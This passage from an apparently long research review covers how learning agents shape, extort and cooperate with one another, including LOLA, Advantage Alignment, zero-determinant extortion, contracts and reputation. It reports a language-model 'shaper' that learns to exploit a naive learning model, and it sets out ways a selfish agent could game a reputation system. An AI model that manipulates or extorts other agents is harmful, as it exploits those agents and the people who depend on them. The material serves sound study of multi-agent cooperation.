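If the agent ignores the last round (*x* = *y*), this is negative and the co-player learns to defect. If the agent plays tit-for-tat (*x* = 1, *y* = 0), it is 3 − 2*q*, which is always positive. Suppose all three probabilities start at 0.5. The naive part of the update lowers both *x* and *y* at a rate of 0.75, while the shaping term raises *x* at 10.5η and lowers *y* at 14η. When η is above about 0.07, *x* rises and *y* falls, so the agent moves towards tit-for-tat although nobody has programmed it to reciprocate.

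Experiments gave the same result. Two LOLA agents that could calculate their gradients exactly mostly played tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06, close to the −1 of mutual cooperation. Two naive learners had averaged −1.98 in the same version of the game. When the LOLA agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, they averaged −1.17. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the co-player's policy from its moves, not far above the 50% expected from agents that take every coin.

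Foerster and colleagues also checked whether a player would gain by switching learning rules:

| Agent's rule | Co-player's rule | Agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| **LOLA** | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| **LOLA** | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

An agent gets a higher return by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whether its co-player uses naive learning or LOLA. Second-order LOLA, which assumes that the co-player uses LOLA, brings no further improvement. LOLA only partly passes the incentive test, because these comparisons cover only a few gradient-based learning rules. Foerster and colleagues expect that a co-player searching more widely could find ways to exploit LOLA.

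LOLA's main weakness is that it assumes the co-player is naive. *COLA* (2022) points out that this is false when two LOLA agents play each other, and describes their behaviour as "arrogant" because each tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to the same assumption, since the agents act as if the co-player will comply. If the co-player has stopped learning, the shaping term still accounts for an update that will not happen.

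### Advantage Alignment: concern that can change sign

LOLA also needs second derivatives, which are noisy and expensive to estimate in large networks. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler rule that does much the same job. It uses advantages. A player's advantage at step *t* is the amount by which the moves just made raise its expected future reward above what it expected beforehand. An ordinary policy-gradient agent makes a move more probable when its own advantage, A¹<sub>t</sub>, is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A¹<sub>t</sub> with

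A\*<sub>t</sub> = A¹<sub>t</sub> + βγ (Σ<sub>k<t</sub> γ<sup>t−k</sup> A¹<sub>k</sub>) A²<sub>t</sub>.

The parts of the added term are:

- A²<sub>t</sub> is the co-player's advantage, or how much the current moves benefit the co-player.
- The sum in brackets is the agent's own past advantages, with older ones counting for less. It is positive if the interaction has gone better than the agent expected and negative if it has gone worse.
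- β is how strongly the co-player's choices follow the rewards it expects, and γ is the discount factor.

The rule follows from Duque and colleagues' assumption that the co-player makes a move more often the more future reward it expects from that move. The agent can therefore encourage moves that benefited it by raising the co-player's reward afterwards, and discourage moves that harmed it by lowering that reward.

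The result resembles the fixed concern for others described earlier, which puts a weight on the co-player's reward, except that the weight now depends on the history. If β = 1, γ = 0.9 and only the previous step matters, the weight is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 when the agent's advantage at that step was +1, and −0.81 when it was −1. The agent now has two possible moves, each of which lowers its own reward by 1. One raises the co-player's reward by 3, and the other lowers the co-player's reward by 3.

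| Last step | A\* for helping | A\* for harming |
|---|---|---|
| **Went well for the agent (+1)** | −1 + 0.81 × 3 = 1.43 | −1 − 0.81 × 3 = −3.43 |
| **Went badly for the agent (−1)** | −1 − 0.81 × 3 = −3.43 | −1 + 0.81 × 3 = 1.43 |

After good treatment, the agent learns to pay for helping. After bad treatment, it learns to pay for punishing. LASE, by contrast, never punishes.

Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update contains a similar product of the two players' advantages, under some restrictions on how the policies are written. They also prove that the term their rule adds is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The rule therefore avoids one fault of LOLA, which can push agents away from stable outcomes. But constant mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so the rule does not help two agents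 start cooperating if both already always defect.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the rule's formula for more than two players, which multiplies each co-player's current advantage by the same sum of the agent's own past advantages. Every co-player therefore gets the same weight, so an agent that one free rider has treated badly becomes hostile to all of them. LASE at least estimates a separate weight for each co-player.

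In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. In a three-by-three Coin Game, they cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and constant defectors could not exploit them.

Duque and colleagues also used a negotiation game in which two agents bid for items that they value differently. Each agent does best by taking everything, but both do better if each item goes to the agent that values it more. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well together but kept cooperating when selfish agents took advantage of them. This is direct evidence that fixed concern has the weakness expected from the payoffs. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted constant defectors. The stakes were low, though, since an unconditional cooperator averaged 0.25 against a constant defector, which averaged 0.30.

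The hardest test was a seven-player version of Harvest where five copies of the agent shared the orchard with two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit scores 1, the Advantage Alignment agents averaged 1.63 each, more than any other method tested. That figure comes from the best of ten training runs.

These experiments amount to fixed-defector tests, because Duque and colleagues matched their trained agents with a range of existing policies but did not train a new exploiter against those agents. The method estimates the co-player's advantage from the co-player's rewards, which an unknown co-player may not reveal. In the negotiation game, they made both agents' valuations public to make the comparison fair.

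### Extortion

In LOLA's results table, the naive learner earned more with LOLA than with another naive learner (−1.54 against −1.99), but LOLA kept the larger share of the gain. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, had already shown how far a player can skew the split in its own favour.

Press and Dyson studied strategies that remember only the previous round. Four probabilities describe each strategy: the chance of cooperating after mutual cooperation, after being exploited, after exploiting the co-player and after mutual defection. For some choices of these probabilities, the two players' long-run payoffs lie on a straight line, whatever the co-player does. Press and Dyson call these zero-determinant strategies because the proof works by making a determinant equal to zero.

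An extorter chooses the line

(own payoff − P) = χ × (co-player's payoff − P),

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With χ = 3, the extorter's gain over mutual defection is always three times the co-player's. For payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, one strategy that enforces this has the cooperation probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. Against three simple co-players, it produces these average payoffs:

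| How often the co-player cooperates | Extorter | Co-player |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Half the time, at random** | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| **Always** | 3.73 | 1.91 |

When the co-player always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds. The co-player averages 1.91, well below the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, but it can't do better by changing its strategy. An agent that simply learns its best response will therefore learn to always cooperate, and it still gets more than its security value of 1.

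As χ grows, the extorter's best payoff rises towards 4.33, but the co-player's payoff falls towards 1, so the co-player loses its reason to cooperate. Setting χ = 1 gives a fair split, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce it.

Press and Dyson simulated a learner that improved its payoff in small steps against an extorter with χ = 5. In every run they tried, the learner ended up cooperating fully, giving the extorter 3.94 and itself 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens.

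The co-player's other option is to refuse by always defecting. In the example above, this lowers its own payoff by 0.91 points per round and the extorter's by 2.73. That loss may lead an extorter that can adapt to change its strategy, but if the strategy is fixed, refusing only lowers both payoffs, as it did in Chicken.

People can also give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer strategies. When the games were long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate strategy earned more than a generous one, and over half of the extorters averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

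However, extorters do badly against each other. The strategy above never cooperates after mutual defection, so two copies of it eventually defect together and earn 1 each per round from then on. This helps explain a finding from earlier research, cited in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, that extortionate strategies do not take over evolving populations.

### From extortion to cooperation

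*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) argues that extortion is a stage on the way to cooperation. Its "learning-aware" agents are trained to maximise their total reward over a series of games with a naive learner, which updates its policy after each game. A learning-aware agent therefore benefits from early moves that lead the naive learner to cooperate later.

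Their argument has three steps, each of which they tested in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma:

1. Learning-aware agents extort naive learners. They learned to do so even when they started out always defecting, and the policies they learned were close to Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies.
2. Two extorters push each other towards cooperation. The best response to an extorter is to cooperate more, so when both players are extorters, each has a reason to become more cooperative. When the researchers took agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other, they became cooperators.
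3. A mixed population supplies both pressures. Playing naive learners pulls an agent away from constant defection and towards extortion, and playing other learning-aware agents pulls it from extortion towards cooperation. Agents trained in a mixed group learned to cooperate with each other, while a group made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection.

Far-sighted agents need short-sighted, or naive, learners in their group in order to cooperate. Without them, an agent never sees a co-player change its behaviour from one game to the next in response to how the agent treated it, so it has no evidence that conditional cooperation would increase its reward. In the mixed group, constant mutual defection is no longer a Nash equilibrium, because any agent can gain by learning to shape the naive learners.

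The same argument explains when LOLA succeeds. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the real co-player's current policy. If it simulates only a step or so of learning, the simulated learner still resembles the co-player, so both pressures act on LOLA and it learns to cooperate. If it simulates 20 steps, the simulated learner ends up far from the real one and only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents with this longer look-ahead earned little together, with each trying to extort the other. When they froze one of the agents and trained a new naive learner against it, the frozen agent extorted the learner.

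Meulemans and colleagues derived a learning rule called COALA-PG to move beyond games with exact gradients. It needs neither the co-player's parameters nor its learning rule. Naive learners usually update on a batch of many games, so a single move has only a tiny effect on the co-player's next policy, but that policy then affects every game in the batch. COALA-PG accounts for this by adding up the later rewards from all of these games and scaling down the current game's reward to match. An earlier method that gave the current game too much weight ended in mutual defection.

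COALA-PG was also tested in CleanUp-Lite. COALA-PG agents trained with naive learners got those learners to do more of the cleaning and to fire the disabling beam less often. The naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the older methods. When the training group also included other COALA-PG agents, the COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly among themselves.

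### Cooperation from agents that adapt within a game

Meulemans and colleagues divided their mixed population into agents that learn quickly and agents that observe this learning over many games. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed that division. Its agents are recurrent networks that see everything that has happened so far in a 100-round game. Such a network can work out what kind of co-player it faces and adjust its play without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Ordinary training changes the parameters more slowly, over many games. Each agent can therefore learn quickly within a game and shape other fast learners across games.

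Weis and colleagues trained each agent against another learning agent in half of its games and against a random fixed strategy in the other half. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agents got no label identifying their opponent.

The learning agents trained with either A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, or Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the moves and rewards in a game. The agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds and makes the moves with better predicted outcomes more probable. Under both methods, the learning agents converged to cooperation with each other across ten random seeds.

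Two changes to the training removed the cooperation:

- **Identified co-players.** The researchers told each agent at the start of a game whether it faced another learner or, if not, exactly which fixed strategy it faced. The learning agents ended in mutual defection.
- **No fixed strategies.** The agents trained only against another learner. They again ended in mutual defection. For PPI, the researchers also replaced the games between fixed strategies in its initial training data with random moves, so this comparison changed two things at once.

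Weis and colleagues explain both results the same way. An agent has to learn to adapt within a game only if it meets varied co-players and can't tell in advance which one it is facing. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can keep a separate response for that case, and if that response is to defect, cooperation from the other side won't change it.

They then took the process apart, using PPI agents:

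1. They trained an agent against the fixed strategies only. Within a game, it quickly found the best response to whichever strategy it met.
2. They froze this adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, drawing it into cooperation on unfair terms.
3. They took two agents that had learned to extort in this way and trained them against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation within the game, and training then strengthened the change until they cooperated.

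The A2C extorter averaged about 1.25 per round against the frozen agent, compared with about 0.9 for the PPI extorter. In the game used, mutual cooperation gives 1 and no zero-determinant extorter can get more than 1.5. The A2C extorter played irregularly, which suggests that it had found a strategy suited to that opponent. When two A2C extorters trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later returned to defection.

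### Are the resulting agents protected?

Exploitability is a defect in most of the designs covered so far, but in shaping it helps produce cooperation. When an agent adapts to its co-player, the co-player can gain by offering cooperation, even if the offer is unfair at first. The best response to an agent that nobody can influence, such as a constant defector, is to defect as well. Making every agent impossible to exploit from the outset could therefore remove the pressure that leads them to cooperate.

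This claim is about training and leaves open whether the trained agents can protect themselves. There is some reason to think they can. Half of their training games were against fixed strategies, many of which defect often, so they had good reason to learn not to keep cooperating with a defector. The other half were against co-players that were learning to extort them. Partway through training, the agents did defect often against strategies that did not reciprocate.

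But the new extorter exploited the agent trained only against fixed strategies, and Weis and colleagues did not report testing the final cooperators against a trained exploiter. In their explanation, the mixed training keeps the agents adapting, and adapting makes them open to extortion, so the final cooperators might be exploitable too. If two agents cooperate because their attempts at extortion balance, their cooperation doesn't show how either would respond to a stronger extorter it met after its training had ended.

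The experiment would be easy to run with the existing set-up. If a new extorter could get no more than the payoff for mutual cooperation, the training would have produced both cooperation and protection. If it could again get 1.25, designers would need to add protection afterwards or keep training the agents against new extorters.

### Shaping language models

Language models can also learn to shape each other. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted the approach for them in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, using a method called ShapeLLM. Both players used Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters. Each read a description of the game and chose a move by producing a single token.

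One copy of the model was a naive learner that updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after each series of five games, to maximise its total reward over the series. The shaper's prompt contained the previous round's moves and a count of each outcome in the series so far, which gave it indirect information about how the naive learner was changing.

The Prisoner's Dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Two naive learners ended up defecting and earned 1 each. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the learner 0.10. This is worse for the learner than zero-determinant extortion. With these payoffs, an extorter can't get more than about 3.67, because it has to leave its co-player better off than under mutual defection. The naive learner would have earned ten times as much by always defecting. During training, the shaper first cut back its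 cooperation sharply, held it steady long enough to keep the learner cooperating, then slowly withdrew most of the rest.

The shaper also won almost every round of Matching Pennies, a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and got its preferred outcome in Chicken. It succeeded in all three games against learners with varying initial inclinations to cooperate. Giving a naive learner a summary of the current game did not produce the same effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the shaper's advantage did not come simply from having more information.

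The same method had good results when the shaper's interests were closer to its co-player's. In a Stag Hunt where hunting stag together gives each player 4, two naive learners averaged 1.30 because most pairs settled on hunting hares. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. The shaper had nothing to gain from exploiting its partner, so self-interest was enough for it to lead them both to the better outcome.

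Garcia Segura and colleagues had to change the shaper's rewards to get cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They raised its reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the naive learner's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then led the learner to cooperate, and the learner earned an average of 2.86, close to the 3 it would get from full cooperation.

The form of this added reward matters. The researchers also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs, but found that this made the shaper cooperate while its co-player defected, which is the same weakness that fixed concern has. A bonus given only for mutual cooperation makes cooperating worthwhile only when the co-player cooperates too. Against a defector, the shaper still gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it still has a reason to protect itself by defecting.

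These experiments used one small model, single-token moves and games with two choices. Piche and colleagues have since trained language models with Advantage Alignment, which aims at reciprocity instead of one-sided gain. But the result for the naive learner points to a risk for any agent that keeps learning from its interactions. A co-player can teach such an agent to cooperate in return for almost nothing, even if its designer gave it perfectly selfish goals.

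## Changing the rules: contracts, reputation and choice of partner

The agents described so far protect themselves through their own rewards, strategies or learning rules. The rules of the environment can provide some of this protection instead. For example, an online marketplace can hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive, so that neither side has to judge a stranger's honesty. Under similar rules, a helpful agent could stay simple, and even a selfish co-player would have a reason to treat it well. The case for such rules is strongest in groups, where an agent has trouble protecting itself alone.

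### Why groups are harder than pairs

Suppose four players, A, B, C and D, play a public goods game. Each starts a round with 10 points and decides whether to put them into a shared pot. The pot doubles, and all four split it equally, whether or not they contributed. Each contribution of 10 points returns 5 to every player, so the contributor loses 5 and the other three gain 5 each.

| Who contributes | A | B | C | D |
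|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone** | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **A, B and C** | 15 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| **B and C** | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Only C** | 15 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| **Nobody** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If D free-rides, A can respond as tit-for-tat would, by withholding its own points. D's payoff then falls from 25 to 20, which is what it would get under full cooperation, so the punishment gives it no reason to change. B and C, who did nothing wrong, fall from 15 to 10. A gains 5 points, so its punishment looks exactly like free-riding. If B and C respond to A in the same way, everyone ends up with 10. To leave D worse off than under full cooperation, at least two of the other players must withhold, and if two do, the remaining contributor gets only 5.

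Blame is also harder to assign in a group than in a pair, where there is only one other player. If the players see only their own payoffs, B can tell from a drop from 20 to 15 that one of the other three kept their points, but not which one.

In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters that players can tell each other apart. They had 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five. In one condition, each player had a different colour and everyone could see how much the others had recently cleaned. In the other, players saw their four companions as identical and could see only their own contribution. People cleaned significantly more when they were identifiable, and their groups earned more. They did this mainly by taking turns cleaning the river.

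Learning agents showed the same difference, but Hughes, Zhu and colleagues had trained them with a penalty for cleaning less than the group average. The experiment therefore shows that identification helps players who care about their reputation. A purely selfish agent would need some other reason to care about its reputation.

### Contracts that charge the free-rider

A rule can penalize D alone, which A could not do. Suppose anyone who withholds must give up 6 points, which the other three split equally. A player who withholds saves 5 points but loses 6, so contributing is best whatever the others do. If D withholds anyway, it ends up with 19 points and the others with 17 each.

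*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) added contracts of this kind to multi-agent learning. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract that specifies which behaviour triggers a transfer of reward. If every other agent accepts, the transfers apply throughout the game. If any agent refuses, they all play the original game. The agents can still choose any action, since the contract changes only their rewards. A contract binds the agents in advance, whereas an agent that gives voluntarily can stop at any time.

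In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a contract that makes a lone defector pay its co-player 2.5 is enough to make cooperation the better choice. Defecting on a cooperator then yields 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating, which removes greed as a motive to defect. Cooperating with a defector also yields 2.5, more than the 1 from defecting in return, which removes fear as a motive. Two selfish players have good reason to sign the contract, because they would get 3 each with it and 1 each without it.

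Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When every agent sees the full state of the game, a single agent proposes the contract, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group its highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its own policy, starting from any point in the game. Enforcing the contract requires identifying who departed from the agreed behaviour, either from the agents' actions or from the state that follows. The attribution problem therefore remains, but one party can solve it for the whole group.

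The theorem guarantees a high total but doesn't guarantee that it is divided fairly. The proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and can include a payment for signing, so it can take almost all of the gain. In the four-player game, the group earns 80 points under full cooperation, and each player gets 10 without a contract. The proposer can leave the other three with barely more than 10 each and keep nearly 50. The others still do best by signing, but this counts as exploitation because an equal split would have given them 20 each. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers, though this might lower the total. They also show that letting several agents make proposals can leave the total below its maximum.

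The experiments tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. Each game had a hand-designed form of contract with one adjustable amount. In Cleanup, the other agents together paid an agent up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste it removed. In Harvest, an agent paid up to 10 points for picking an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby. In a traffic game, an ambulance lost 100 points for each step of delay, while the cars ahead of it lost only 1. The ambulance could pay those cars to let it through.

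In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total reward in groups of every size, far more than selfish learners or agents that could only make gifts. Ordinary learning did worse in Cleanup with four or eight agents, probably because an agent can't judge a proposed contract until it has learned how everyone would behave under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept. With this training, they did at least as well as a single controller running all the agents in almost every complex game, except Harvest with two agents, where the agents had so much space that there was hardly a dilemma.

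### Who enforces the contract?

In these experiments, the environment transfers the reward automatically, so no agent can break a contract. Outside such environments, somebody has to observe what happened, decide whether it broke the terms and collect the payment. A critic can reasonably say that contracts then only replace trust in the co-player with trust in the enforcer.

The exchange can still be worthwhile, because an enforcer only has to check whether a specified event took place, whereas an agent that protects itself has to predict how each new co-player will behave. One enforcer can also serve thousands of agents. The owner of a shared platform is often well placed to act as enforcer, because it already records what agents do and controls what they can obtain. However, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that current institutions assume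 human-speed oversight is enough, which may not hold when agents deal mostly with each other.

Without a platform owner, the players have to enforce the rules themselves. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), an earlier report on the Cleanup experiment with human players, describes a "ticketing" tool that let a player give up 4 points to take 40 from another. A ticket affects only its target, so it avoids the harm that withholding does to B and C.

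But a player has to give up some of its own points to fine another. If A fines D and D starts contributing, A, B and C each gain 5 points a round, although only A gave up points for the fine. Each of the three would therefore do better if another imposed it. The original dilemma about contributing is replaced by one about enforcement, which is milder when imposing a fine takes few points.

### Reputation and the judgement of strangers

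Reputation can discourage defection without binding transfers. Under indirect reciprocity, players help those with a record of helping others. Even if a defector never meets its victim again, later partners can see its record and may refuse to help it.

Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and everyone cooperates with players in good standing and defects on the rest. A player who defects on a cooperator loses its good standing. The next stranger defects on it, and it must cooperate anyway to restore its standing. Its incentives are the same as against tit-for-tat, except that the punishment comes from the population rather than from a single partner. Cooperation is therefore again worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 2/3.

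This works only if players who punish a defector keep their own good reputation. A social norm is the rule that assigns a good or bad reputation to behaviour, and Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared several norms. A population of 500 agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. The agents played single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs and could see their own and their partner's reputation. A central system then updated the reputations. The table shows the reputation each action earned under four of the norms, and what the population learned.

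| Norm | Cooperates with good | Cooperates with bad | Defects on good | Defects on bad | Population learned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stern Judging** | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperate |
| **Simple Standing** | Good | Good | Bad | Good | Cooperate |
| **Image Score** | Good | Good | Bad | Bad | Defect |
| **Shunning** | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defect |

Both successful norms give a player a good reputation for defecting on a bad partner. Under Image Score, anyone who punishes a defector looks like a defector too, which was A's problem in the public goods game. Under Shunning, a player who meets a bad partner gets a bad reputation whatever it does, so bad reputations spread through the population.

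Even with a suitable norm, cooperation spread widely only after a tipping point. At first, agents that defected on everyone competed with agents that cooperated only with partners that had good reputations. Once enough agents had learned to cooperate selectively, the rest quickly did the same. Fewer selective agents were needed to reach that point under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing.

The learning algorithm also affected whether the population learned to cooperate. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Q-learners with public reputations did not learn to cooperate unless the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or an extra bonus. Chiva Gil got better results from algorithms with noisier updates and from those that adjusted for how often an agent had tried each action.

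All of these agents received a norm that somebody had to choose for them. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) criticises earlier models for not explaining how a population could establish a norm from scratch. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) argues that choosing a norm is harder in larger groups because the context of each action is more complex. For example, if a player withholds its points from a pot it shares with two good players and one bad one, it punishes the bad player but also harms the good ones. Stern Judging doesn't specify whether that action is good or bad.

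### Can a co-player game its reputation?

Chiva Gil's central system records every move correctly, and everyone sees the same record. A selfish co-player would look for ways around the system, some easier to block than others.

Players can cheat a reputation system by changing names. If newcomers start with a good reputation, a player can defect, return under a new name and defect again, earning 5 every round. If newcomers start with a bad reputation instead, a player has to spend a round cooperating with a defecting partner, for 0 points, before it can exploit anyone. Alternating between 0 and 5 gives an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 from steady cooperation. However, honest newcomers also have to spend a round earning 0.

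An agent can also exploit reputation by building a good name when the stakes are small and then defecting when they are large. If the stakes in one meeting are 100 times higher than usual, the agent gains 200 points by defecting and loses only 3 in the next ordinary round. Defecting is then worthwhile at any realistic discount factor, so a group needs either a record that accounts for the stakes or a contract for large transactions.

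False reports are the hardest to deal with. If the record depends on what agents tell each other, a defector can falsely accuse its victim. Chiva Gil plans to study noisy and dishonest gossip but has no results yet. For now, the evidence for reputation among learning agents applies mainly to settings where a trusted system observes behaviour directly.

### Choosing a partner

A record of past behaviour is more useful if an agent can use it to choose a different partner. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, let selfish Q-learners choose whom to play. In each round, every agent saw every other agent's last move and picked one agent to play in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. The chosen agent could not refuse. The agents were rewarded only with their own payoffs from these games and got no separate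 reward for choosing well.

When the experimenters paired agents at random, the agents learned to defect and never recovered. When agents chose their partners, their behaviour passed through four phases:

1. At first, they had not learned how to choose, so a good record brought no benefit and almost all of them defected.
2. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to find partners who had just cooperated, and they exploited them.
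3. From about 5,000 episodes, agents began to defect against partners with a record of defection. Exploitation fell steeply, and mutual cooperation started to rise.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most encounters were cooperative and most agents played something like tit-for-tat.

In the second phase, partner choice alone did not protect helpful agents. A visible record of kindness at first attracted exploiters. It eventually helped cooperators because they were chosen more often, which gave them more games and more chances to learn that cooperating with each other was rewarding. Anastassacos and colleagues did not let agents refuse a partner, so the protection came from retaliation. A right to refuse might have shortened the second phase.

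The results also depended on how often the agents experimented with random moves. Those that made more went through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end, and those that made too few had difficulty reaching the cooperative phase.

Threatening to leave a partner works only if a better one is available. It also does little in games like Cleanup, where all agents depend on the same river and a free-rider benefits from the others' cleaning even if no one chooses it as a partner.

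### Comparing the remedies among language models

Researchers have tested these remedies with different agents and games, so their results are hard to compare. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the remedies on the same six language models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and matched it three times with every combination of the others.

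The models played four games. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game, there was a Traveler's Dilemma, in which undercutting the other player's number pays, and a Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to invest with another who may keep the proceeds. The models played each game once without any help, and then under the following arrangements:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and remember the last three rounds.
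- **Reputation:** players change partners every round and see a partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, and so on.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party move for them. It can cooperate if everyone has delegated to it and defect otherwise.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on their actions, and the payments then happen automatically.

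For mediation and contracts, each model proposed terms and the players voted on them. The table shows the average share of the possible gain the models achieved, where 0% is what they would get if everyone defected and 100% is what they would get if everyone cooperated. The percentages for single games follow from the average payoffs Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | All four |
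|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| **Reputation, basic** | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| **Reputation, fuller** | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| **Mediation** | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| **Contracts** | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

The differences between the arrangements are clearest in the public goods game. Repetition achieved less than half as much there as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although players could see who had free-ridden. This fits the four-player example, in which withholding contributions to punish a known free-rider also hurts the players who contributed. Contracts did slightly better in the public goods game than in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, as expected, since their penalty applies only to the free-rider.

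The fuller reputation record did worse than the basic one in all four games. In theory it should have helped, because players need it to distinguish justified refusals from selfish ones, as the successful norms in Chiva Gil's experiment do. But the models don't seem to have used it that way. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet, and they never appealed to reciprocity in their written reasoning under reputation. Shortening the record also tended to improve results. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models handle long histories badly, and add that the fuller record requires everyone else to judge each dispute between two players correctly. They gave the models no norm for judging disputes, and leave open whether an explicit one would help.

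Even when the group's total is high, one player can do worse under a contract than it would have done without one. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have got if everyone had cooperated. Claude's results varied greatly between repetitions, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

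The researchers then simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models scored best. Without any arrangement, the more cooperative models died out and the gain fell to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 99%. This simulation comes close to the incentive test, since it shows whether someone choosing a model would profit by choosing a defector. But users could choose from only six general-purpose models, none of them trained to exploit the others. Tewolde and colleagues suggest studying purpose-built agents in later research.

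### One agent for each user, or one for all

Another way to change the setting is to reduce the number of separate agents. If a single agent acts for everybody, it has no co-players to exploit or to guard against. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared this arrangement with teams in which each user had their own agent. They used five recent models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings:

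- Researchers shared a limited computing budget for jobs of differing importance.
- Programmers shared limited testing capacity before a software release.
- Patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Groups of people placed a joint food order or made a joint booking, and one of them had a special request.

Teams did worse than the single coordinator in every setting, even when their agents could message each other. The table gives results for two Claude models. The budget and release figures are shares of the best achievable value, and the clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs.

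| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| **Software release** | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| **Clinic** | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams that could not exchange messages almost never honoured it, and in the computing budget they achieved only 7% and 2% of the best value.

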